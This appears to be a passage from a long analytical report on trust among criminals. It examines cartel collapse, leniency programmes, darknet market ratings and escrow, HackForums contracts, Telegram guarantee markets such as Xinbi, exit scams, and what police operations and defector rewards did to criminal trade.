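Levenstein and Suslow identified cheating as the main cause of collapse in only six of the 81 cartels, including one in aluminium phosphide that lasted eleven months. Others lost control of the market to outsiders. For example, Chinese producers raised their share of the vitamin B6 market from 3 to 48 per cent between 1991 and 1993, and Roche said that by 1994 the cartel's members had recognised that their agreement was no longer viable. The earlier survey also found that entry by new firms and failed bargaining ended cartels more often than cheating did.

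In a statistical analysis of cartels' risk of breaking up in a given year, those with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up on their own, while those that punished members were more likely to. Punishment may be a symptom of trouble, since members who agree about their shares have little reason to punish each other.

The compensation result also has a weakness. The researchers could not date the schemes from the documents, so they recorded only whether a cartel had ever used one. A cartel that lasted fifteen years had more time to set up a scheme than one that lasted a single year, which may explain some of the association between compensation and long life. Monitoring had no significant effect on these break-ups, but this is weak evidence about whether monitoring matters, because so few cartels did without it.

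As the two-firm example would suggest, a cartel was more likely to break up if one of its members earned too little to cover the interest on its debts, and so had little reason to protect next year's profits. General interest rates made no difference to these cartels. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) analysed more than 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found more break-ups when real interest rates were high. The results may differ because interest rates varied much more over this longer period.

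### How leniency programmes create distrust

A *leniency programme* spares or rewards the first cartel member to confess. The United States strengthened its programme in 1993 by offering automatic immunity from criminal penalties to a firm that comes forward before an investigation begins. The European Commission introduced a programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

Suppose that for each of two firms, continuing to collude is worth 100 and the fine is 300. Without leniency, a firm that confesses pays the fine like its partner, so it keeps quiet even if it distrusts the partner. Now let the first to confess go free, with a coin toss deciding who was first if both confess at once. A firm that believes its partner will confess with probability q can expect

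100 × (1 − q) − 300q

if it stays silent, and

−150q

if it confesses. Silence is better only when q is below 40 per cent. Each firm also knows that its partner is making the same calculation, so a rumour that one of them has hired a lawyer could be enough to send both to the authorities.

If collusion is worth only 20, a firm will confess once it thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that its partner will confess. A leniency programme should therefore be most effective against cartels that are already doing badly.

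Two cases fit this prediction. After investigators caught the French company Rhône-Poulenc in the vitamins cartel, it confessed to fixing the price of methionine, another feed additive, but did not disclose a methylglucamine cartel. The methionine cartel had little effect on prices by then because a large competitor, Monsanto, refused to join. The methylglucamine cartel had only two members, who controlled the whole world market. In the second case, members of a wax cartel failed to agree on prices at a Hamburg hotel in February 2005, and Shell applied for leniency the next month.

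A smaller discount creates less distrust. If the first to confess still paid half the fine, staying silent would be the better choice in the example whenever q is below 77 per cent. Levenstein and Suslow point out that American immunity from prosecution does not protect a firm from its customers' lawsuits, so few firms can confess without paying anything. They also cite the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo, who showed that partial leniency can even make collusion easier.

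American leniency applications rose from about one a year under the old policy to about two a month under the new one. This shows that firms used the programme, but not that fewer of them fixed prices. In the international sample, cartels were much more likely to break up after 1995. However, the lysine investigation became public that year and the authorities put more resources into international cases, so the change cannot be credited to leniency alone.

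The sample also exaggerates the change because it includes only cartels that were still active after 1990. A cartel that began in 1980 and collapsed in 1985 could not be among the 81, so the early years look safer for cartels than they were.

Levenstein and Suslow studied American prosecutions and report no significant impact from the adoption of a stronger amnesty policy. But the most important effect would be on cartels that never formed because the partners feared each other, and those leave no records. Laboratory experiments can come closer to measuring this effect because researchers can see groups that decide not to collude.

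### The cartels nobody caught

All these samples depend on what the authorities discovered, and there are several reasons to think that discovered cartels are unusual.

Long-lived cartels have more time to get caught. If the authorities have a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering any active cartel, they will find 10 per cent of those that last one year and 65 per cent of those that last ten. A sample of convicted cartels would then make the typical cartel look much more durable than it is. But Harrington notes that discovered cartels may be the less effective ones, and the most successful may never be discovered. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either is.

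The tools that help cartels cooperate also create evidence against them. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that used a trade association were less likely to collapse on their own but more likely to be broken up by the authorities, probably because associations keep written records. Two firms that raise prices by watching each other, without meetings or scorecards, would probably not appear in the sample. The case files may therefore exaggerate how much trust infrastructure firms need to collude.

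Studying cartels that operated legally can reduce the problem, because researchers do not have to rely on prosecutors to find them. For much of the last century, authorities treated international cartels as beyond their reach, and American law allowed exporters to collude in foreign markets. Studies of international cartels from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries found average lives of 5.3 to 8.3 years, not far from the 8.1 years of the recent sample. This suggests that the long lives of convicted cartels are not just a result of which cartels get caught.

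The comparison is imperfect because the older samples also favour cartels that lasted long enough to leave records. Legal cartels could also use tools that illegal ones have to avoid. Members of an early bromine cartel paid each other when sales did not match the agreement, and between the wars the American aluminium company Alcoa and its European rivals sold in Japan through a single distributor. A shared distributor prevents secret discounts because the members no longer sell to customers separately. Levenstein and Suslow found neither arrangement among the 81 modern cartels, and explain that cash payments would leave a trail and a joint sales agency would quickly attract the authorities' attention. The purchases that Haarmann & Reimer had to make from ADM were a clumsier substitute for cash payments, but they looked like ordinary trade.

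## Transaction records from darknet and Telegram markets

Illicit online markets make much of their record-keeping public, because buyers need some reason to trust sellers they have never met. Researchers can copy these records and study thousands of ordinary deals, including those that never led to an arrest. By contrast, cartel members hid their scorecards, and researchers learned of them only through investigations.

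### One purchase, step by step

Silk Road, the first darknet market built like an online shop, opened in January 2011 and lasted 33 months. *Online Black-Markets* describes how Silk Road became the model for later sites. A typical listing shows a picture of the goods, the customers' ranking of the seller, the accepted payment methods and the escrow arrangement.

Suppose a seller lists a drug for $100 and spends $60 to supply it. He earns $40 if he delivers and $100 if he keeps the money and sends nothing, so cheating earns him $60 more.

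A buyer first checks the seller's ratings. In *Reputation in the Internet black market*, Hardy and Norgaard (2016) describe buyers who give zero to five stars with a short note and post longer reviews on forums. Some sellers give away samples to attract good reviews. A seller will deliver if a bad rating would cost him more than $60 in future profit, but the threat of a bad rating does little to deter a seller who plans to quit soon.

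In escrow, the buyer pays the site, which passes the money to the seller once the buyer confirms that the parcel arrived. A seller who sends nothing therefore doesn't get paid, even on his last day of trading. Escrow protects buyers less against poor quality, because they may confirm delivery before finding out how strong the drug is. It also lets buyers cheat by claiming that a parcel they received never came.

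When a buyer complains that an order never arrived, the site's operators settle the dispute, according to *Ordinary people, criminals, addicts and recreational users*, a study of Swedish court judgments. Such complaints are hard to check because customs may have seized the parcel. *Dark net drug markets* lists border control among the costs that influence how people value the goods. The operators act as guarantors, much like the Neapolitan who watched over horse sales, but they also hold users' money, and some have disappeared with it.

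Finally, the buyer leaves a rating, which may not be honest. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, mention the threat that a seller will refuse a refund or replacement parcel to a buyer who leaves a bad review. On Silk Road 3.1, a later market with the same name, about nine in ten deals received a perfect score. Nearly all sellers may have delivered, or some unhappy buyers may have kept quiet.

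### Do buyers pay more for a good rating?

In the study that Dafoe and colleagues cite, Przepiorka and colleagues found that well-rated sellers charged more and still sold faster. Higher prices normally slow sales, so buyers must have valued something about these sellers, whether the rating itself or better goods.

In *Reputation in the Internet black market*, Hardy and Norgaard use cannabis listings from Silk Road to examine how a seller's reputation affects prices. Norgaard (2017), in *Economics of Illicit Behaviors*, dates the listings from November 2013 to October 2014. The original site had closed by then, so the listings must come from a successor. Hardy and Norgaard write that only feedback and reputation kept the market functioning, and conclude that a market built on them can handle a vast array of goods. This overstates the role of ratings if the site also held payments in escrow,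 as these markets usually did. In the $100 example, even a newcomer with no rating has good reason to send the parcel while the site holds the money.

On Silk Road 3.1, Holtkamp and colleagues found no price premium for good ratings on average. They collected records of 10,465 sales between 82 sellers and 4,809 buyers from January 2017 to February 2018. The operators had just wiped all accounts, so every seller started afresh. The records show what buyers paid, whereas earlier studies typically used asking prices. The researchers also compared each seller's prices across months, which removes lasting differences between sellers, such as a reliably better product. Prices did not change significantly when a seller's share of five-star ratings rose or when their written reviews became more favourable.

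They suspected that reputation would matter more where buyers had more to fear. They found no consistent pattern for drugs with harsher legal penalties, but doubts about quality seemed to matter. Ratings and reviews affected the prices of drugs such as heroin and cocaine more than those of prescription drugs, whose packaging and markings buyers can check in a photograph. Non-prescription orders cost $82 less than prescription orders when a seller's reviews were ten points below average, and $22 more when the seller's reviews were at their best.

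These figures do not show a large price premium for highly rated sellers in most of the market. About nine in ten sales were of non-prescription drugs, so if the average effect of ratings was close to zero, their effect on the price of those drugs cannot have been large. Part of the gap in the effect of ratings between the two types of drug arose because prescription drugs became cheaper as sellers' star ratings rose, which we would not expect if buyers pay for trust.

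Holtkamp and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that good ratings raise prices overall, although about 41 per cent of its studies found no effect or a negative one. Buyers may stop relying on ratings once they know a seller. On Silk Road 3.1, 5,994 sales (57 per cent) were repeat purchases from the same seller. Duxbury and Haynie also found that networks of past trades influence prices and revenue in anonymous illegal markets.

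Ratings could also be working even if they don't visibly affect prices. If all sellers deliver because they fear a bad rating, they will all have five stars, and none can charge extra for it. Sales records also leave out buyers who saw a poor rating and went elsewhere.

A better test would remove the ratings of sellers who are otherwise unchanged. This happened when one of the two dominant drug platforms unexpectedly disappeared, and sellers who moved to other platforms lost their ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, found that prices fell by up to 9 per cent on average. They also estimate that a 1 per cent increase in a seller's rating raises the seller's price by 1 per cent. Ratings and prices both recovered after about three months. The displaced sellers may also have lowered prices by increasing competition, but a lasting increase in competition would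 not explain why prices recovered.

A 9 per cent drop in price is a rather mild penalty. Suppose the seller in the example posts 50 parcels a month. If he loses his rating, his price falls from $100 to $91 and climbs back steadily over three months. That costs him about $675 (an average of $4.50 on 150 parcels). Without escrow he gains $60 on every parcel he fails to send, so he could keep the money for 12 orders, start again under a new name and still come out ahead.

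If these invented numbers are at all realistic, the effect of ratings on price would not be enough to keep him honest. Much of his incentive would have to come from escrow or the fear of losing sales altogether. The real penalty for cheating could also be larger than 9 per cent, because the displaced sellers had done nothing wrong and some old customers may have recognised them.

### A contract system for HackForums

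HackForums is a long-running cybercrime forum whose members used to advertise there and close their deals elsewhere. In June 2018, the administrators introduced a contract system to reduce scams, according to a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper by the Cambridge researchers who studied it. Their paper, *Turning Up the Dial* (Vu, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), analyses nearly 190,000 of these contracts from a two-year period.

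One member proposes a contract that sets out what each side owes, and the other has 72 hours to accept. Afterwards they can rate each other or open a dispute. The forum does not officially offer escrow, so a member who cheats mainly risks his reputation. Members can keep a contract's terms private, but the terms become public if there is a dispute.

Contracts were optional until 1 March 2019, when the forum made them compulsory for all deals and threatened to close the accounts of members who avoided them. That month, members created 172 per cent more contracts than in February and completed 73 per cent more.

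The rule itself may have caused much of this increase, since deals that members had previously made off the record were now recorded. Nobody has comparable records from before June 2018, and the figures cannot show how many of the March deals were new. Most of the additional contracts never led to a completed deal.

The share of contracts in dispute fell at the same time, from 2 or 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. This does not necessarily mean that members had become more honest, because the number of contracts had risen by 172 per cent. If the number of disputes had stayed the same, that growth alone would have reduced a rate of 2.5 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

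The volume of trade is weak evidence about a trust tool, because it can change substantially while the tool stays nearly the same. Completed contracts peaked at about 5,000 in April 2019 and fell to about 3,000 a month by early 2020, although contracts remained compulsory. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, they rose to more than 5,500 in April 2020. The forum had only added a contract for giving away goods in return for endorsements. Vu and colleagues attribute the surge to changes in members' lives. Forum posts from those months suggest that schoolchildren were bored at home and that adults had lost work or were spending their government stimulus cheques.

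The records are more useful for comparing members. After contracts became compulsory, newcomers with more negative ratings completed fewer deals, but the same was not true of established members. Many successful newcomers began with small currency exchanges, which gave them a record before they tried larger deals. *Breaking the Ice* (Marjanov, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) found that making a contract's full details public also signals trustworthiness, and that newcomers benefit most.

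Members nevertheless preferred to keep their contracts private. More than half of new contracts were public in August 2018, but only about a tenth were once contracts became compulsory. Public contracts were more likely to be completed (57 per cent, compared with 42 per cent of private ones), though this may be because honest members had less to hide.

A record of past conduct could not have mattered much to many members, because almost half of those who proposed contracts proposed only one, and half of the newcomers in the year after March 2019 were active for less than a day. The system was more useful to people who traded often. About 5 per cent of members took part in over 70 per cent of contracts, and Vu and colleagues conclude that the records helped to concentrate trade around this group. Cong and He hoped that automatic refunds would help newcomers compete with established sellers,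 whereas a system that relies on past deals gives an advantage to those who already have some.

### Buyers who consent and people who do not

The outsiders include a drug buyer's family, anyone he robs, and people who live near the street corner where he might otherwise have bought the drug. Some buyers resell the drugs, and their customers never see the ratings.

Darknet markets could make the drug trade safer for some people. Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store* argues that online sales seem better than street dealing and the gang violence that comes with it, and that ratings, escrow and random quality checks should improve the drugs. *Hydra*, a study of what its subtitle calls the world's largest darknet market, reports that the site tested some of the drugs on sale and even offered medical consultations online.

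The evidence for this argument is limited. Vital City acknowledges that its claim about quality depends on economic theory being right. According to the Swedish study, customers see these markets as less violent than open drug markets, but their impressions do not show whether anyone else is safer. The study also warns that online markets could attract people who would not have bought drugs on the street.

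*Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* cites the Global Drug Survey, in which the share of respondents who got at least some of their drugs from darknet sites rose from 4.7 per cent in 2014 to 15 per cent in 2020. The respondents are not a random sample of drug users, and the figures do not show how many darknet buyers had switched from a street dealer.

Whether outsiders gain depends largely on how many darknet purchases replace street purchases. Suppose 100 people each make a purchase on a darknet site, and 80 of them would otherwise have bought on the street, while the other 20 would not have bought at all. Every purchase does 2 units of harm to the buyer's family, and a street purchase does another s units to the neighbours through violence. The total harm to outsiders is 80 × (2 + s) without the site and 200 with it, so the site reduces that harm if s is above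 0.5. If only 50 of the buyers would have used the street, s has to be above 2.

There is no comparable argument that the trade in stolen data protects outsiders. Mell points out in *Reputation in the market for stolen data* that stealing payment details takes different skills from using them. A thief therefore has a reason to sell to a fraudster. The fraudster has to take the thief's word for what he is buying because, as *Criminal clickbait* explains, generally only the vendor knows the true quality of the goods.

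A fraudster buying stolen cards is in the same position as the coachman choosing a horse. If a working card is worth $20 to him and half the cards for sale no longer work, he will pay at most $10. Ratings that identify honest sellers let a thief with working cards charge up to twice as much for them. A drug seller who delivers what he advertised may prevent an overdose, but a card seller who does so makes it more likely that the cardholder loses money. The two trades can use the same tools, and *Online Black-Markets* illustrates the standard darknet listing with an offer of a stolen credit card.

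Sellers of hacking tools also rely on escrow. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) followed a market, which it calls RuMarket, for seven years and found that it systematically punished cheats and that most sellers used its escrow service. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examined exploit.in, a forum where sellers offer services that help malicious software avoid detection. The forum encourages and sometimes requires members to use its own escrow service. Both sites give customers some protection against being cheated when they buy tools or services for attacking other people's computers.

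HackForums is harder to classify. Members trade hacking services there, but also video editing and homework help. About three-quarters of its completed public contracts involved currency exchange, such as PayPal money for Bitcoin. The University of Cambridge paper *Would you trust a cybercriminal?* describes these exchanges as cash-out services for money that members had presumably obtained illegally. If so, the outsiders are the people who lost the money, but the contracts do not identify them.

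### Guarantee markets on Telegram

Some of the largest operations of this kind serve fraudsters. A *guarantee market* is a group of Telegram channels whose operator takes deposits and holds escrow for the sellers. Sellers on Tudou Guarantee offered money laundering, stolen personal data, ready-made websites for fake investments, and software that changes a scammer's face and voice on video calls, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

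When a fraudster hires a launderer to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash, the launderer gets the money first and could keep it. In a typical guarantee market, the launderer must first leave a deposit with the operator. For a purchase such as a fake website, the operator can hold the customer's payment until the seller delivers. In a dispute, the operator reviews the evidence, makes a ruling, and can compensate the customer from the seller's deposit.

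The deposit protects customers only up to its value. If the launderer has deposited $50,000, one customer can safely send him up to that amount. But if three customers each send him $50,000 at the same time, he can disappear with $150,000 and forfeit only the deposit. The operator has to limit how much the launderer handles at once, or rely on him to value his future business more than the money he could steal.

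Estimates of the size of these markets come mainly from Elliptic, a London company that traces cryptocurrency payments:

- Xinbi Guarantee has handled at least $24 billion since 2022, according to the Elliptic estimate that Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, cites.
- Tudou Guarantee handled about $12 billion after its launch in 2023, an Elliptic estimate that Infosecurity Magazine reports.
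- Huione Guarantee handled over $27 billion before Telegram closed it in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's article on Elliptic's findings. Reddick gives $31 billion without saying who made the estimate.

Elliptic has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells its ability to trace criminal payments, and large totals make the problem look urgent and the company look capable. It also helped the US Secret Service seize wallets connected to Xinbi in September 2026. The totals could still be correct, because blockchain payments leave a permanent public record. But they depend on decisions about which addresses belong to a market, and outsiders cannot easily check those decisions.

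By comparison, Vu and colleagues estimate that all completed HackForums contracts over two years, including private ones, were worth at least $6.2 million.

### Why the totals do not measure the effect of escrow

A market's total can be higher or lower than the amount victims lost. If a fraudster steals $100,000 and sends it through two launderers on the same market, the theft can add $200,000 to the total. Some payments may be unrelated to fraud, since Tudou also had gambling operations. The total also leaves out stolen money that criminals launder elsewhere.

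Even an exact figure for the victims' losses would not show how much the escrow contributed. Fraud may have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper software or more workers in scam compounds, and the fraudsters would then have needed more laundering even without escrow. HackForums had a similar surge in 2020, though its trust tools barely changed.

The sellers' willingness to pay the operator is better evidence that the service helps them. Reddick reports that two of the seized Xinbi wallets, which held $12 million, had been used to collect vendor payments. Sellers presumably would not pay for a guarantee that brought them no business, although they may have been paying partly to advertise to a large audience. The service could also benefit criminals without increasing the harm to their victims.

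Suppose a fraudster expects to take $100,000 from a victim and pays a launderer 15 per cent. If the guarantee works, he keeps $85,000. Without it, one launderer in five disappears with everything, and he keeps $68,000 on average. If the scam costs him $50,000 to run, he will go ahead either way. The guarantee makes him $17,000 richer on average, and the victim loses the same amount. If the scam costs $75,000, he will go ahead only with the guarantee, so the guarantee causes the victim's entire loss. Both scams add $100,000 to the market's total.

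Guarantees probably matter most for small operators who have to deal with strangers. A large criminal group may have launderers it has used for years, or employ its own. Someone starting out alone has to buy a fake investment site from one stranger and hire another to move the money, and either could rob him. Elliptic's totals combine both kinds of customer, so we cannot tell from them how many frauds depended on the guarantee.

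## What happened when police attacked trust among criminals

When police shut down a guarantor or a rating system, most of the criminals who used it remain free. Comparing their trade before and after the shutdown therefore comes closer to showing the tool's effect than any count of a market's sales. If escrow and ratings sustain a harmful trade, it should shrink when police destroy them, but if they only make the trade more convenient, it should continue much as before.

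Police can close a market, which removes its escrow and ratings, or they can make criminals doubt the people they deal with. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a parcel worth $130 to him. If police close the site while it holds his payment, he loses $100 once and can then buy elsewhere on the old terms. But suppose he would pay $1,000 to avoid being identified, and he learns that police secretly ran a site and collected customers' addresses. Ordering from the next site gains him $30 if it is genuine and costs him $1,000 if it is a trap, so he will order only if he thinks the chance of a trap is below about 3 per cent. A successful deception can therefore reduce trade on markets that police never touched.

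Real operations also involve arrests and seizures. Trade may fall because sellers fear prison, even if they trust their partners as much as ever.

### Operation Onymous

On 5 November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several darknet markets and arrested 17 people. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five of the largest markets from January 2014 to March 2015. The police closed three of them but not Agora or Evolution.

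The researchers used the number of buyers' reviews to estimate sales. Reviews fell for about nine weeks, even on the two surviving markets, so the operation frightened people beyond its targets. The number of active sellers had nearly recovered within about a month. Two months after the operation, the two surviving markets appeared to handle about twice as many sales as all five markets had before it.

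Prices hardly changed, although under a standard theory of drug enforcement, sellers should have raised them to compensate for a greater risk of arrest. Perhaps the remaining sellers saw no greater risk, or did not want to lose loyal customers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni add that sellers may have kept the price the same but sent less of the drug, which the listings would not show.

They also argue that buyers turned to fewer, more trusted sellers. Their evidence is that the average seller's share of sales stopped falling after the operation. But the average share in a market is always one divided by the number of sellers, so this measure shows only that fewer sellers were active. With 1,000 sellers, the average is 0.1 per cent whether they all sell the same amount or one of them makes nearly every sale.

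The copies of the sites were incomplete and varied in quality from week to week, so the timing of the recovery is approximate. But the general pattern is well supported. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* traced Bitcoin payments on 31 markets between 2013 and 2019, of which 24 closed abruptly because of raids or scams. Total trade fell only temporarily after closures. Users who moved to another market had traded more than those who did not, and they tended to choose large markets that already shared many users with the closed one.

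Market closures had not ended the online drug trade a decade later. When European police shut down the drug market Archetyp in June 2025, it had over half a million active users, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*.

### From Huione to Xinbi

Guarantee markets on Telegram, which hold deposits and escrow for fraudsters' suppliers, have survived several attempts to close them. In May 2025, Telegram deleted thousands of channels linked to two of them, Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee. Both soon resumed under new names, according to TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, cited in Хакер's *США заблокировали более $52 миллионов в крипте, связанной с даркнет-площадкой Xinbi Guarantee* (2026).

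TRM found that Xinbi's daily inflows nearly doubled between May and December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* reports that Xinbi benefited from the decline of Huione and Tudou Guarantee. Tudou was winding down by January 2026. American officials say criminals moved from Huione to Xinbi after the US Treasury named Huione's payment arm a money-laundering concern, according to The Insider's *США ввели санкции против криптоплощадки Xinbi Guarantee*.

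This growth shows that some customers moved, but closing Huione may still have reduced the total trade. Suppose Huione had handled $80 million a day and Xinbi $20 million. If Huione vanished and Xinbi doubled, the daily total would fall from $100 million to $40 million. Measuring the real change would require figures for every guarantee market, including Huione's successors. ITC.ua's *Вперше в світі накладено санкції на найбільший китайський криптовалютний хаб* reports that Elliptic was following more than 30 platforms similar to Xinbi in March 2026, when Britain sanctioned Xinbi. Even the figures for a single market are uncertain. TRM puts Xinbi's lifetime transactions at over $36 billion, while the US Treasury estimates over $24 billion.

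Xinbi also reduced its dependence on Telegram. Around June 2025, it began moving sellers to a separate messaging app, and it had its own payment app. Disruption to its Telegram channels reduced activity in December 2025, but Хакер, citing TRM, reports that transactions recovered early in 2026 because users had switched to the two apps.

In September 2026, the United States sanctioned Xinbi and the companies behind both apps. A court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and the government took control of $52.8 million in 52 wallets, according to Reddick. That is only three or four days of Xinbi's average turnover, based on the Treasury's estimate of its size.

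Elliptic, which helped with the operation, argues that the damage went beyond the money frozen, because customers now know that their wallets "may be identified and frozen at any time". Suppose a fraudster places $1,000 in escrow for a service that will bring him $1,150. The deal is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of losing the money to a freeze is below 13 per cent. The frozen wallets held about 0.2 per cent of everything that had passed through Xinbi, so his past experience would hardly deter him. To be deterred, he would have to expect freezes to become far more common, or fear that a freeze would also reveal his identity.

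Xinbi appeared to be offline after the operation. But the darknet markets took one or two months to recover from Onymous, so a few weeks is too short to tell whether Xinbi's customers have found another guarantor.

### When the operator steals the escrow

Market operators have also damaged trust on their own. In an *exit scam*, they disappear with the money they hold for users. SheepMarket's administrator took $6 million this way in November 2013, according to *Online Black-Markets*.

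A much larger exit scam followed in March 2015. Evolution, by then the largest darknet market and known for its professionalism, stopped users from withdrawing money and blamed technical difficulties. The site went offline within a week, and its operators kept about $34 million. Eschenbaum and Liebert used this disappearance to measure what a rating is worth.

An operator's honesty depends on how long he expects to stay in business. Suppose he holds $34 million in escrow and earns $1 million a month in fees. Ignoring interest, honesty earns him more than theft only if he expects the market to last more than 34 months. The prospect of a police raid shortens the time he expects to have, so closing some markets may encourage the operators of others to steal. This fits the case of Wall Street Market, whose owners appeared to be planning to leave with over $14 million in escrow when police seized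 it in 2019, according to South China Morning Post's *No honor among thieves*. The case does not show that fear of the police prompted the plan.

Users kept trusting escrow after these thefts. Many of Evolution's sellers moved to Agora, which worked the same way, so its operators could have robbed them too. The alternatives were poor, since a buyer who refuses escrow must trust an anonymous seller directly.

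They also tried to repair the damage. SheepMarket's users traced the administrator and published his identity, which punished him without a court. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* reports that someone later set up a site called DarkNet Trust to verify sellers. It also reports findings by the security company Trend Micro that many users feared police surveillance or another exit scam. These fears are evidence that trust had suffered, but people can complain about a market and still buy from it.

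### What a seller can take to the next market

Darknet markets recover quickly partly because some of what buyers know about a seller survives a closure. Each seller publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching private key secret, so old customers can confirm that they are dealing with the same person on a new site, even though his ratings are gone. After the FBI seized Silk Road in October 2013, buyers used these keys to find their sellers again, and *Online Black-Markets* concludes that the sellers' reputations remained untouched.

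That conclusion is too strong for later closures. Sellers who moved from Evolution to Agora had to charge less until they had rebuilt their ratings, which Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate cost them $4,800 each on average. If their reputations had moved with them in full, they would have had no reason to cut prices.

Records of more than 7,500 seller accounts on Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay show that the sellers who moved between markets and kept their identity were mainly successful ones, and that their history gave them an advantage over newcomers. Some of that advantage may come from skill or better goods, which sellers also take with them. Either way, police who close a market leave its best sellers with much of what made them successful, and may even help them by removing weaker competitors who have no reputation to take with them.

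The seller's identity is therefore the obvious target for police who want to do lasting damage. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni suggest that police go after the most important sellers and undermine the rating systems, instead of investing in closing more markets.

### The market that police ran themselves

In the summer of 2017, American and Dutch police tried to undermine trust among criminals in Operation Bayonet. The Dutch police had secretly taken over a market called Hansa. In early July, the FBI closed AlphaBay, a much larger market, without announcing it. Many of AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa, where the police had switched off the encryption of private messages so they could read customers' addresses. On 20 July, the Dutch police closed Hansa and announced that they had been running it for 27 days.

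Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined all 220 sellers who registered on the forum of another market, Dream Market, in July and August. They used a search engine that matched sellers' names and encryption keys across sites to find where each had traded before. About half came from AlphaBay, only 2 per cent came from Hansa alone, 8 per cent had used both of these closed markets, and the remaining 40 per cent had no traceable history. (The paper's text gives 40 per cent for AlphaBay, but its count of 131 sellers with a known past implies about half.)

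Hansa was a much smaller market than AlphaBay, so fewer of its sellers would have moved to Dream Market in any case. The small number from Hansa therefore does not by itself show that infiltration worked better than closure. If, for example, AlphaBay had 5,000 active sellers and Hansa had 200, and the same proportion of each moved, 25 times as many would come from AlphaBay.

Sellers from AlphaBay began to arrive right after it closed. After the Hansa announcement, the number of sellers from Hansa stopped growing, while the number with no known past rose. Some of these were probably old sellers who had abandoned their names and keys. The researchers caught a handful who had made mistakes, such as registering the new key with an old e-mail address. Others may have been beginners attracted by the gap in the market.

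Two-thirds of the 131 sellers with a known past had kept both their name and their key. The operation therefore did not cause general panic among the sellers who moved, although the most frightened may have quit or would be hard to identify.

A seller who starts over loses his record, and his old customers can no longer recognise him. If all 89 sellers without a known past had given up good reputations, and each had lost $4,800, as Evolution's sellers did, they would have lost about $430,000 in total. The loss per seller could be higher, because Evolution's sellers had kept their keys, so their old customers could still recognise them.

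Dream Market meanwhile went from about 20 new users a day to more than 60, and became the leading market. The study is good evidence that infiltration can make some criminals abandon their reputations. It does not show that drug sales fell, because it did not measure sales and followed sellers for only about six weeks after Hansa closed.

### LockBit and its partners

Police used similar methods against LockBit, a group that supplied ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Independent hackers, known as affiliates, carried out the attacks and shared the ransom with the group. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took over LockBit's website and used it to publish information about the group. Affiliates who logged in saw a message saying that police had information about them.

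The police also reported that LockBit had kept data from some victims who had paid. Ransomware gangs often threaten to publish stolen files and promise to delete them after payment. Victims who don't believe that promise have less reason to pay, so the disclosure could directly protect people outside the gang, even if its affiliates stayed loyal.

LockBit had a new site running within days. Affiliates who no longer trusted it could move to another ransomware group, much as drug sellers had moved to Dream Market. The police also seized servers during the operation, so a fall in LockBit's attacks would not show how much of the damage to the group came from lost trust.

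### Rewards for mafia defectors

Police can also make partners doubt each other by offering a reward for betrayal. Since 1991, Italian law has offered amnesty, protection and financial benefits to former mafiosi who cooperate with the authorities. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues explain in *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption* that the aim was to break *omertà*, the mafia's code of silence. Leniency programmes for companies use the same idea, but mafiosi who confess risk being murdered, a danger companies do not usually face.

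Suppose a mafioso faces 20 years in prison but would serve only five if he testified. If he regards being murdered as equivalent to 60 years in prison, testifying is worthwhile only if the added risk of murder is below 25 per cent. A shorter sentence alone may therefore not be enough to persuade him. Protection lowers that risk, so every other member has to consider that his partners may talk.

A later version of the research, *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime*, compared Italian data from before and after the 1991 law. The programme appears to have strengthened deterrence and helped prosecutors, though its success seems to have depended on court efficiency. This makes sense because the programme is a promise to defectors, who gain little if trials take years while the men they named remain free to find them.

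The state also cracked down on the mafia after mafiosi murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute some of the crackdown's effects to the law. The link with court efficiency helps a little in separating the two, since a national crackdown should also have reached places with slow courts. But efficient courts may have made the crackdown more effective too. Some mafiosi also talked to the authorities without the law, as Tommaso Buscetta had done in the 1980s.

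The law still has an advantage over a raid. After police close a market, its members can regroup on another website, but the reward remains available to every mafioso arrested later.

### Did the trade only move?

Exit scams allow a rough comparison between police action and betrayal by insiders. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* counted seller names on 39 darknet markets between October 2013 and November 2015. The count dropped by 627 after Onymous, a police operation involving 17 countries, and by 910 after Evolution closed in an exit scam by a few administrators.

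The larger drop does not prove that betrayal harms trust more. Evolution had grown to about 72 per cent of the reviews in Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's sample, so its closure would have removed many sellers even if the operators had returned all the money.

The main objection to all these figures is that sellers who disappear from view may have moved. Of the sellers who had worked only on the markets that Onymous closed, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found 8 per cent on Agora or Evolution 12 weeks later. The other 92 per cent may have changed their names, joined smaller markets or gone back to selling on the street rather than quit.

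Suppose police close a market with 1,000 sellers. Eighty reopen elsewhere under their old names, 400 reopen under new ones, and 520 quit. A researcher who tracks sellers by name will report that 920 quit and 400 newcomers arrived. Counting active sellers across all markets avoids this mistake, because the total doesn't depend on their names. By that measure, Operation Onymous had little lasting effect.

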